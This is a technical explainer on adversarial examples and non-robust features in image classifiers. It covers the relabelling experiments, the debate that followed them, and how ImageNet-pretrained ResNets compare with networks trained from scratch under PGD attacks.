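# Non-robust features in pretrained image models: what transfers to downstream tasks, and how robust pretraining compares

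## Transfer learning, adversarial examples and non-robust features

Transfer learning means training a model on one task and then adapting it to another. In image classification, the first task usually uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and the second uses a smaller dataset, such as one of pet breeds or aircraft models. This helps because labelled images are expensive. Oxford-IIIT Pets, a common test case, has 3,680 training images for 37 breeds of cat and dog, roughly 100 per breed, which is very little for a network with millions of weights. A network trained on ImageNet already has detectors for edges, textures and fur, so it needs far fewer images to learn the new task.

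The downstream model may also inherit non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the pixels can reverse. Image classifiers rely in part on these patterns. Published experiments partly conflict on whether non-robust features survive the move to a new task and whether they help or hurt there.

### Pretraining, linear probing and full fine-tuning

A classification network has two parts. The backbone turns an image into a list of numbers (512 of them in ResNet-18, a small convolutional network), and a final linear classifier turns that list into one score per class. Pretraining fits both parts to the large source dataset, which produces the pretrained model. The smaller target task is called the downstream task. Adapting the model to it involves replacing the final classifier, which has one output for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with a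 new one that has an output for each new class.

Linear probing trains only this new classifier and keeps the backbone frozen. For ResNet-18 on Pets, that means fitting about 19,000 of some 11 million weights. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues call this fixed-feature transfer in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), and Zhang, Sang and colleagues call it partial fine-tuning in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* (2021). Full fine-tuning trains all the weights on the target data, usually with a smaller learning rate for the backbone than for the new classifier.

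The difference between linear probing and full fine-tuning matters for non-robust features. In linear probing, the backbone stays fixed and computes the same features from an image as before, and the new classifier only learns how to weight them. In full fine-tuning, training on the target data can overwrite these features, though how much it does so is an empirical question.

To see what pretraining contributes, Zhang and colleagues compare the fine-tuned model with a control trained from scratch, meaning from random weights on the target data alone. Both are separate from the pretrained model before any adaptation. The control was not trained on ImageNet, so it cannot have inherited anything from that dataset.

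### Adversarial examples and the size of a perturbation

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make the model err. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the term formally for an image $x$ that the classifier assigns to its correct class $c$. An adversarial example is then any valid image $z$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ that the classifier assigns to a different class.

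Two definitions of distance are in common use. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers normally divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 therefore allows every colour value to change by up to 4 on the original scale.

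An ℓ2 limit of 3 is of the same order as an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, although the number is much larger. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, so a change of ℓ2 length 3, spread evenly, moves each value by about 2/255. Neither limit's set of allowed perturbations contains the other. A change of ℓ2 length 3 could turn three black pixels fully white, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids, while a perturbation that moves every value by 4/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, twice the ℓ2 limit.

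A value of $\varepsilon$ can therefore be interpreted only with its norm and pixel scale. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses an ℓ∞ size of 4/255 for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 images in ten classes, it uses 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. Zhang and colleagues also write $\varepsilon = 0.5$, but for an ℓ∞ attack. They almost certainly mean 0.5/255, since an ℓ∞ budget of half the full pixel range would let an attacker turn every image into the same flat grey. That would make their attacks about an eighth of the usual ImageNet size.

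### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ on the training images small. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it, replaces each image's loss with the worst loss anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of that image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

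Here $y$ is the correct label, $\delta$ the perturbation and $\mathcal{D}$ the data distribution. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, which in practice each training step approximates by taking a few gradient steps on the pixels. For the outer minimum, the training step then updates the weights on the perturbed images. The extra gradient steps make training slow. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of 1,440 fine-tuning configurations, uses ten pixel steps per image and estimates that this takes about ten times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

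Robust pretraining is adversarial training on the source data, whereas standard pretraining uses unmodified images. Adversarial fine-tuning is adversarial training on the target data, starting from a model pretrained either way. One can also fine-tune a robustly pretrained model without adversarial examples.

Robust pretraining lowers clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unmodified test images. Salman and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, with a range of perturbation sizes. Its clean ImageNet accuracy was 75.8% after standard training, 62.8% after robust training with an ℓ2 perturbation size of 3, and 63.9% with an ℓ∞ size of 4/255. The two perturbation sizes are comparable by this measure too.

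### PGD, AutoAttack and robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within $\varepsilon$. Croce and colleagues point out that nobody can compute this exactly for a large network; for ℓp-bounded perturbations, the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer. Researchers instead report accuracy under a particular attack, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy because a better attack might have succeeded on images where this one failed.

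The usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Starting at or near the original image, it repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Each step moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ then pulls the result back to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. "PGD-10" means ten such steps. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

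PGD, as people ran it, turned out to be less reliable than hoped. Croce and Hein identify two main causes. One is the fixed step size. If it is poorly chosen, the loss soon stops rising and extra iterations add little. The other is the cross-entropy loss, the standard training loss for classifiers. When a network assigns nearly all its probability to the correct class, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 would have this effect without changing any of its decisions. Researchers call it gradient masking when adversarial examples still exist but the gradient no longer leads to them.

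AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built as a remedy, combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far;
- Auto-PGD on a different loss, whose value does not depend on the scale of the scores;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision;
- Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients at all.

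An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. One CIFAR-10 network shows why using several different attacks helps. Its clean accuracy was 81.3%, and the cross-entropy attack alone reduced that only to 79.7%, but the full set reduced it to 40.2%. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of 49 published models. The difference was more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8, but only 3 points for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. PGD's error therefore varies widely between models, so a comparison of differently trained models that uses PGD alone deserves some suspicion.

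In transfer studies, measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack used. On Pets, the model that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch had a clean accuracy of 60.6%. At the same tiny $\varepsilon$, its accuracy was 40.2% under PGD-10 and 5.6% under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues also report a decline ratio, the share of clean accuracy lost under attack. For this model, it is 34% under PGD-10 and 91% under AutoAttack.

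Robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack is also an upper bound on true robust accuracy. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) presents newer attack ensembles that match or beat AutoAttack on most defences for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and argues for plotting robust accuracy over a range of perturbation sizes $\varepsilon$ rather than reporting it at a single value. Most transfer studies report it at one or two values.

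### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The word "feature" has a precise meaning in Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They take a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ from images to real numbers, shifted and scaled so that it has mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it correlates with the label, that is, if for some $\rho > 0$

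$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

It is robustly useful (a robust feature, for short) if some correlation $\gamma > 0$ is left after an adversary has done its worst to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations. A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but has a negative correlation under attack. It helps on ordinary images, and an adversary can turn it against the classifier.

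Whether a feature is useful and robust depends on the task and the allowed perturbations. The perturbation set $\Delta$ is defined by a norm and an $\varepsilon$, so a feature can be robust at $\varepsilon = 1/255$ and non-robust at $8/255$. The distribution $\mathcal{D}$ determines the task, so a feature that is useful on ImageNet may be useless for telling cat breeds apart.

In this framework, a classifier takes the sign of a weighted sum of its features. For a deep network, Ilyas and colleagues define the features as the outputs of the second-to-last layer, which are the backbone's outputs. Linear probing therefore keeps the features and learns new weights. Standard training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because only a feature's usefulness matters for lowering the loss. Ilyas and colleagues also showed experimentally that classifiers can learn from non-robust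 features alone and still do well on ordinary test images.

The definition of a useful, non-robust feature has a known flaw. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, mixed a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The mixture counts as useful and non-robust, although all its predictive power comes from the robust part. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that their experiments rule out such mixtures as an explanation for their results, even if their definitions do not.

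### An example with 401 features

An example adapted from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the definitions. The label is +1 or −1 with equal chance. One input feature equals the label 90% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Another 400 features are each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.1 times the label and standard deviation 1, so any one of them has the same sign as the label only 54% of the time.

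The average of the 400 weak features also has mean 0.1 times the label, but averaging 400 independent values divides the standard deviation by 20, to 0.05. The mean is then two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 97.7% of the time, well above the single feature's accuracy. A classifier that weights all 401 features optimally reaches 98.8%. Standard training therefore favors classifiers that use the 400 weak features.

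Suppose an adversary can shift every input by up to 0.2, an ℓ∞ attack. The mean of each of the 400 features can then move from 0.1 to −0.1 times the label. This puts their average two standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and its accuracy falls to 2.3%. The single feature shrinks from 1 to 0.8 in magnitude at worst, so it keeps its sign and is still right 90% of the time. The accuracy of the classifier that uses all 401 features drops to about 5%.

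Goh gives a formula that applies here. For a feature that is a weighted sum of inputs, with weights $a$, usefulness under attack equals ordinary usefulness minus $\varepsilon\,\|a\|_*/\|a\|_\Sigma$. The denominator is the standard deviation of the sum. The numerator is the largest change in the sum that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. Putting in the numbers gives:

| Feature | Clean accuracy | Usefulness, no attack | Under ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.2 | Under ℓ2 attack, ε = 1 |
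| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single feature | 90% | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Average of the 400 | 97.7% | 0.89 | −0.89 | 0.45 |

The roles are reversed in the last column because an ℓ2 adversary can use its whole budget to wipe out the single feature, but has to spread the same budget thinly over the 400. A feature is therefore non-robust only to a given kind and size of attack, and robust pretraining in one norm does not necessarily remove the features that an attack in another norm exploits.

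Tsipras and colleagues prove that, under the ℓ∞ attack, every classifier for this example faces a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With these numbers, any classifier that is right on 97.7% of clean inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 20.5%. This limit is specific to the example, which has no feature that is both robust and nearly perfectly predictive, whereas real images may well have such features. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task where a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training still produces a non-robust one.

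### Three questions to keep apart

Low robust accuracy in a fine-tuned network cannot establish whether non-robust features transferred from the pretrained model. The network may have learned its non-robust features from the target data. It may also lack robustness for reasons unrelated to useful features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) stress in *Discussion and Author Responses* that adversarial examples can also come from defects such as overfitting to a finite sample. Establishing whether features transferred requires tracing particular ones from the pretrained model to the fine-tuned network.

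Non-robust features that transfer may not raise downstream accuracy, because they may not correlate with the new labels. Testing whether they do raise it requires comparing clean accuracy with and without the features. Robust accuracy is not relevant to this question.

Even if non-robust features help on a downstream task, a robustly pretrained model might do as well or better without them, because robust pretraining might produce other features that are at least as useful. If the robustly pretrained model does better, that doesn't show that non-robust features were harmful, because adversarial training changes the backbone in many ways besides removing them.

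## Experiments with training sets that contain only non-robust features

Non-robust features can help on a downstream task only if they carry real information about what an image shows. One way to check is to build a training set in which only these features predict the label, train a new network on it, and test the network on ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues did this in 2019, and much later work either reuses their method or disputes what it shows.

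### Relabelling perturbed images

The method starts from an ordinary classifier, in this case a ResNet-50 with standard training. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, Ilyas and colleagues then take three steps:

1. Choose a target class $t$.
2. Run PGD on the pixels to lower the classifier's loss for class $t$, staying within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.
3. Store the perturbed image with the label $t$ and discard $y$.

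They train a new network from random weights on the stored pairs, using standard training, and test it on the original test images with the correct labels. The ℓ2 limit is 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. Changes this small are nearly invisible, so a person looking through the new training set would see dogs labeled "cat" and think the labels were wrong.

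The robust features of each image still match its old class, because by definition a change of size $\varepsilon$ cannot remove their correlation with that class. But the first classifier now assigns the image to $t$, so some of the features it uses must have changed to match $t$, and those should be the non-robust ones.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the target class $t$ in two ways. In random relabelling, $t$ is equally likely to be any class, so robust features have almost no correlation with the new labels. In fixed relabelling, $t$ is always the next class in the list, so airplanes are labelled as automobiles and automobiles as birds. Robust features predict these new labels but are misleading on ordinary images. A network that had learned only robust features would classify airplanes in the test set as automobiles, and its accuracy would be close to zero.

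| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in that subset are dog breeds. Unless Ilyas and colleagues balanced the test images, accuracy there mostly measures whether a network recognises dogs.

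Fixed relabelling is the harder test because the network could have fitted its training labels using robust features alone. To check how much it relied on them, Ilyas and colleagues also scored the CIFAR-10 network against shifted test labels, where "automobile" counts as correct for an airplane. The network scored 16.2% on the shifted labels and 43.7% on the true labels, so it relied more on non-robust features than on robust ones.

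They repeated the procedure with perturbations from an adversarially trained classifier, which should have few non-robust features for PGD to change. The new network scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. So the perturbations have to come from a classifier that uses non-robust features. Otherwise, the new network learns the shifted labels from the visible content of the images.

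### Similar features in different architectures

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool other networks too. This may be because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that flips such a feature in one network tends to flip it in the others.

Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-relabelled images made with the ResNet-50. An architecture can do well on ordinary test images after this training only if it can learn the ResNet-50 features that PGD changed. They also measured how often adversarial examples for the ResNet-50 fooled an ordinarily trained network of each architecture. Architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were also fooled more often. The pattern also held when an attack counted as successful only if the network predicted the attacker's chosen class.

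This result comes from only five architectures and one source network, so it may not hold generally. If it does, it complicates the study of pretraining, because a fine-tuned model and a model trained from scratch are both trained on the same target images. They could learn similar non-robust features even if the fine-tuned model inherited none from pretraining.

### Leakage, bugs and distillation

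In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. The overview in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer et al., 2019) reports that two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently reproduced the relabelling experiments, although both had been sceptical. No replication failed, and the disagreement is about how to interpret the accuracies.

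The most damaging comment is that random relabelling still lets robust features predict the new labels. PGD pushes an image towards class $t$ along every feature the classifier uses, including robust ones. For example, if a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can move it by at most 0.1, its correlation with the new random label starts at 0 and PGD can raise it to 0.1. A network can learn from this weak signal.

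Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leak on CIFAR-10 with ten linear features that are provably robust to ℓ2 changes of 0.25. A linear classifier trained on the randomly relabelled images with only these features scored 23.5% on ordinary test images. The corresponding accuracy for the full result on CIFAR-10 is 63.3%. Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which is the figure for restricted ImageNet, so the leak is a larger part of the result than that comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, since Goh tried only linear features.

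Leakage is much less of a problem with fixed relabelling, where Goh's classifier scored 6.8%, below chance. Ilyas and his co-authors reply that they designed fixed relabelling partly to rule out leakage. In the two-class example, swapping the labels gives the cat-or-dog feature a correlation of −1 with the new label, and PGD can only bring it to −0.9, so the feature still indicates the opposite of the new label. The same reasoning rules out Goh's mixed features as an explanation, because PGD would flip only the fragile, useless part and a network trained on the result would fail on ordinary images. The 43.7% from fixed relabelling is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% from random relabelling.

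Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, takes a different line and builds adversarial examples that involve no useful features at all. The method attacks one classifier $f$ while requiring ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, to keep giving the correct answer. Instead of lowering only the loss of $f$ for the target class, PGD lowers

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

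where $x'$ is the perturbed image. A perturbation that changed a feature common to all the networks would raise the second term, so PGD has to find a weakness peculiar to $f$. It succeeds on about 99% of images. Nakkiran then checked whether the perturbations fool a freshly trained network, and whether a network can learn from them under fixed relabelling.

| Perturbation on CIFAR-10 | Fools a fresh network | Accuracy after fixed relabelling, true labels | Same network, shifted labels |
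| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PGD, ℓ2, ε = 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's method, ℓ2, ε = 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary PGD, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

In their replies, Engstrom and colleagues accept these results but argue that fixing the bugs would not make a network robust, because other adversarial examples come from useful features. They add that a new network learns nothing from perturbations that fool no other network, as their comparison of five architectures would predict.

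The reply also claims, less convincingly, that networks trained under fixed relabelling follow the non-robust features more than the robust ones. Nakkiran's runs with ordinary PGD support this only for ℓ2 perturbations, and by a small margin. With ℓ∞ perturbations, the network follows the robust features more, 40.4% to 23.7%. Even so, 23.7% is far above what a network using only robust features would score, so the non-robust features still contribute, though how much seems to depend on the attack and the training set-up.

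Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar effect without perturbing the images. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, used it to label the training images, and kept the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wallace interprets training on relabelled sets as a form of distillation, in which one network is trained on another's predictions. On this view, the first network's errors are informative because they reflect associations it has learned, such as one between green backgrounds and frogs.

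Ilyas et al. reply that this passing of features from one network to another is exactly what they hypothesized. The features must be useful on real images, or the second network would do no better than chance. They also point to Nakkiran's perturbed images, which the first classifier labels just as consistently, although a new network learns nothing useful from them. This reply seems right, but Wallace's experiment shows that wrong labels can carry robust features too, so learning from apparently mislabelled images is not in itself a sign of non-robust features.

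Later theoretical work explains part of this for networks with one hidden layer. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* assumes mutually orthogonal training images and finds that even perturbations of a few pixels can carry enough class information to learn from. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* drops the orthogonality assumption and proves that wide two-layer networks trained on mislabelled adversarial examples make the same predictions as networks trained on correctly labelled clean images. The proof covers any data distribution, so the effect does not depend on properties specific to photographs.

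In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition, where a network stores more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In their toy models, changing the amount of superposition changes robustness. Adversarial training changes the amount of superposition both in these models and in a ResNet-18. This explanation need not conflict with that of Ilyas and colleagues. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses a synthetic dataset whose robust and non-robust features are known in advance, and finds that adversarial training drops exactly the non-robust ones. The network then has fewer features to store, which reduces the need for superposition.

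### Training sets built by matching features

Ilyas and colleagues also built training sets by a second method, which later studies use more often. It takes the backbone $g$ of a trained network, a training image $x$ and an unrelated starting image $x_0$. Gradient descent changes the pixels of $x_0$ to make the backbone's output match its output for $x$:

$$\min_{x_r} \; \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

The finished image $x_r$ gets the label of $x$. Features that $g$ does not compute should stay as they were in $x_0$, and since $x_0$ was a random choice, they have no correlation with the label. If $g$ comes from an adversarially trained network, the result is a robust-only training set. If it comes from a standard network, the images still look mostly like $x_0$, and Ilyas and colleagues call the set non-robust. These are their CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy under ℓ2 attacks:

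| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, robust-only images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, non-robust images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robust-only images gives some robustness, though much less than adversarial training. Part of the shortfall comes from a difference between the constructed images and real ones. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a network trained on a robust-only set reached 62.5% robust accuracy on unseen images built the same way, but 48.3% on real test images. Another likely cause, which *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* (2022) points out, is that the robust-only images still contain some non-robust features.

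### Four kinds of learner

All the networks so far learned from labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are also useful to networks that learn in other ways. They built robust-only and non-robust-only versions of CIFAR-10 and of Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, by matching features from supervised networks. They then trained four kinds of learner on them:

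- a supervised classifier;
- a contrastive learner (SimCLR), which learns to give two altered copies of the same image similar outputs;
- a masked-image learner (MAE), which fills in hidden patches;
- a diffusion model (DDPM), which removes noise from images.

The last three do not use labels, so Li and colleagues got a classifier from each by linear probing on the same constructed images and their labels. They tested all the classifiers on ordinary images.

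The learners differ in accuracy even with the original images, so Li and colleagues report relative usefulness, which is a learner's accuracy from the restricted images divided by its accuracy from the original images. A contrastive learner that scored 80% from the original images and 40% from the restricted ones would have a relative usefulness of 0.5. The overall score for a type of feature is the lowest ratio among the four learners.

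| Dataset | Robust-only, lowest ratio | Non-robust-only, lowest ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.672 | 0.134 |

The supervised learner did far better than this with non-robust features, with a ratio of 0.645 on Tiny-ImageNet. The paper also lists 0.074 for the contrastive learner on Tiny-ImageNet, which is below the stated minimum of 0.134, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint. The minimum ratios for the two datasets are not directly comparable because guessing already gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Completely useless features would therefore have a ratio of 0.1 or a little more there, compared with less than 0.02 on Tiny-ImageNet for any learner with reasonable accuracy.

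Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", patterns that are useful for one way of learning but otherwise carry little information about the image. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training images and that a classifier learns to associate with a class. Non-robust sets made from the other learners behaved broadly similarly. A contrastive learner trained on images built from a contrastive network reached 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a supervised learner trained on the same images reached only 18.7%.

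The design supports only a weaker conclusion. Li and colleagues limited each perturbation in the non-robust sets to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, so each image stays almost identical to its random starting image. For a learner that ignores labels, this set is practically the original dataset, and there is no obvious reason why the resulting backbone should be poor. The difficulty comes afterwards, when a linear classifier has to predict labels that match only the perturbations. The low ratios show that backbones trained without labels hardly respond to perturbations made for a supervised network. The perturbations may still contain information about the classes, as the supervised learner's results suggest.

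Li and colleagues found the same divide when they transferred attacks between networks. Adversarial examples transferred well between a supervised ResNet, DenseNet and Inception network, but poorly between a supervised and a contrastive network, even when both were ResNets. In a related CIFAR-10 test with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, attacking the contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, whereas attacking the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. Part of this gap came from the details of the contrastive loss. A simpler attack, which only pushed the backbone's output away from its original value, lowered accuracy to 33.2%. Li and colleagues accept that the divide between kinds of learner is not absolute.

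This matters less for pretraining than the paper's title suggests. A supervised ImageNet model and a supervised downstream classifier are the same kind of learner, so even a shortcut in this sense could be useful to both.

### Robust-only data under AutoAttack

Li and colleagues also tested whether training on robust-only images produces robust networks, this time with AutoAttack. A supervised learner trained on robust-only CIFAR-10 images from an ℓ2-robust network had a robust accuracy of 18.9% against ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.5. Against ℓ∞ perturbations of size 4/255, its robust accuracy was 12.4%, compared with 14.4% under PGD.

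The stronger attack explains little of the gap between this result and the higher robust accuracy reported by Ilyas and colleagues. They reported 21.9% for attacks of ℓ2 size 0.5, and their better-known figure of 48% is for attacks half that size. An ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 allows changes to a CIFAR-10 image of ℓ2 size up to 0.87, which is larger than in either of those attacks. Removing random flips and crops from training had a larger effect than the choice of attack, lowering ℓ2 robust accuracy from 19.5% to 8.2%.

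The other learners gained almost no robustness from the robust-only images. When the images came from an ℓ∞-robust supervised network, robust accuracy at 4/255 was 3.5% for the supervised learner, 2.7% for the masked-image learner and 0.2% for the contrastive one. Restricting the data this way is therefore not enough to make these learners robust, and Li and colleagues infer that part of the vulnerability comes from the model and how it trains. Non-robust features left in the images are another possible cause, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

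### Entangled features

Li and colleagues treat robust and non-robust features as distinct, but Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that in many cases the two respond to the same parts of an image. A robust feature might respond to a cat's whole face, while a non-robust one responds to the fine texture of its whiskers. A perturbation can imitate a texture this fine, but the texture normally appears only where there is a cat. Springer and colleagues call such features entangled, and distinguish them from features that respond to accidental patterns in the dataset.

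Their test combines the two constructions of Ilyas and colleagues. They train a network on relabelled images, which should teach it only non-robust features, and test it on robust-only images. If the network's features responded to unrelated artefacts, it could only guess, because the test images would not contain those artefacts. If the features respond to whiskers, a robust-only image of a cat should still activate them. The test images came from networks adversarially trained with ℓ2 perturbations of sizes from 1/16 to 1, so the last column gives ranges.

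| Dataset and relabelling | Ordinary test images | Robust-only test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, random | 46.8% | 21.4–23.4% |
| CIFAR-10, fixed | 21.9% | 11.1–14.3% |
| Restricted ImageNet, random | 49.2% | 24.3–31.4% |
| Restricted ImageNet, fixed | 38.3% | 21.8–24.4% |

Leakage of robust features could explain some of the accuracy under random relabelling. Fixed relabelling guards against this, because any robust features the network learned would push its accuracy below chance. On CIFAR-10, the fixed-relabelling network is only 1 to 4 points above chance, so this evidence is weak. The restricted ImageNet result looks stronger, where chance is about 11% if the nine classes are equally common.

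A bigger problem is that the robust-only test images still contain some non-robust features. A network could use these to score above chance without any entanglement. Springer and colleagues also got much lower accuracies from relabelling than Ilyas and colleagues did on CIFAR-10, although both used a ResNet-50. The accuracies were 46.8% against 63.3% for random relabelling and 21.9% against 43.7% for fixed relabelling. Ilyas and colleagues searched over learning rates and other settings, which may explain some of the gap. Entanglement seems plausible, but these experiments don't establish how common it is.

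Springer and colleagues also tested a standard ResNet-50 on images built to match the features of other networks. It classified 58.3% of the images correctly when the features came from another standard network, and 79.9% when they came from a network adversarially trained with small perturbations (ℓ2 size 1/16). The researchers take this to mean that separate networks share more robust features than non-robust ones. Their attack results support this interpretation, as adversarial examples aimed at a particular wrong class rarely transferred from a standard network to other architectures, but transferred much more often from a slightly robust one. This qualifies the evidence that different architectures learn similar non-robust features, since they may share some of these, but fewer than they share robust ones.

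If entanglement is common, it affects what a downstream task could gain. A detector for whisker texture might well help distinguish cat breeds, but a detector for a quirk of how ImageNet's photographs were collected probably would not.

### The same task in training and testing

Every experiment in this section tests a network on the classes the features came from. For example, networks trained on relabelled CIFAR-10 images have to sort ordinary CIFAR-10 images into the same ten classes. The results therefore show that non-robust features are useful within a dataset, but not whether they are useful for a new task. Li and colleagues use linear probing, as a transfer study might, but they too keep to the original classes. Wallace came closest to crossing datasets, by using a digit classifier to label pictures of clothing. A new network trained on those pictures and labels recognised 91% of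 handwritten digits, but this was the same task the original classifier had been trained on.

No published study seems to have pretrained a network on data containing only non-robust features and then adapted it to a different task. In the closest work, Zhang and colleagues pretrain on ordinary ImageNet images and examine the features of the fine-tuned model.

The missing experiment, pretraining a network on such a set and then adapting it to a downstream task, would be hard to interpret. The main advantage of fixed relabelling is that it controls for robust features by tying them to the wrong classes, but this hurts a network only until adaptation replaces its final classifier. A backbone that had learned to detect airplanes under the label "automobile" would be just as useful to the new classifier as one that had learned to detect them under the correct label. Random relabelling would give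 the backbone less reason to learn robust features, but the backbone would still learn some, and the experimenters would have to measure how much of any downstream gain came from them.

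## Fine-tuned models compared with models trained from scratch

For each of seven target datasets, Zhang and colleagues train three ResNet-18 networks: one from scratch as the control, one by linear probing of an ImageNet model, and one by fully fine-tuning that model. They then compare clean accuracy with accuracy under PGD-10.

### Accuracy and fragility under PGD-10

Pets is a dataset where pretraining helps a great deal:

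| ResNet-18 on Pets | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-10 | Decline ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained from scratch | 60.62% | 40.23% | 33.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 89.78% | 15.70% | 82.5% |

The fine-tuned model's decline ratio is (89.78 − 15.70) / 89.78, or 82.5%. On clean images, it is about 29 percentage points more accurate than the model trained from scratch, but under attack it is about 25 points less accurate.

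A higher decline ratio does not always mean that a model has become more fragile on the images it could already classify. A more accurate model may also classify some difficult images that lie close to its decision boundary, and almost any attack will flip those. If the fine-tuned model were correct under attack on every image that the model trained from scratch was, and all its additional images were fragile, its decline ratio would be (89.78 − 40.23) / 89.78, or 55%. The reported ratio is well above that. On at least 24.5% of the test images, the model trained from scratch must be correct under PGD-10 and the fine-tuned model wrong.

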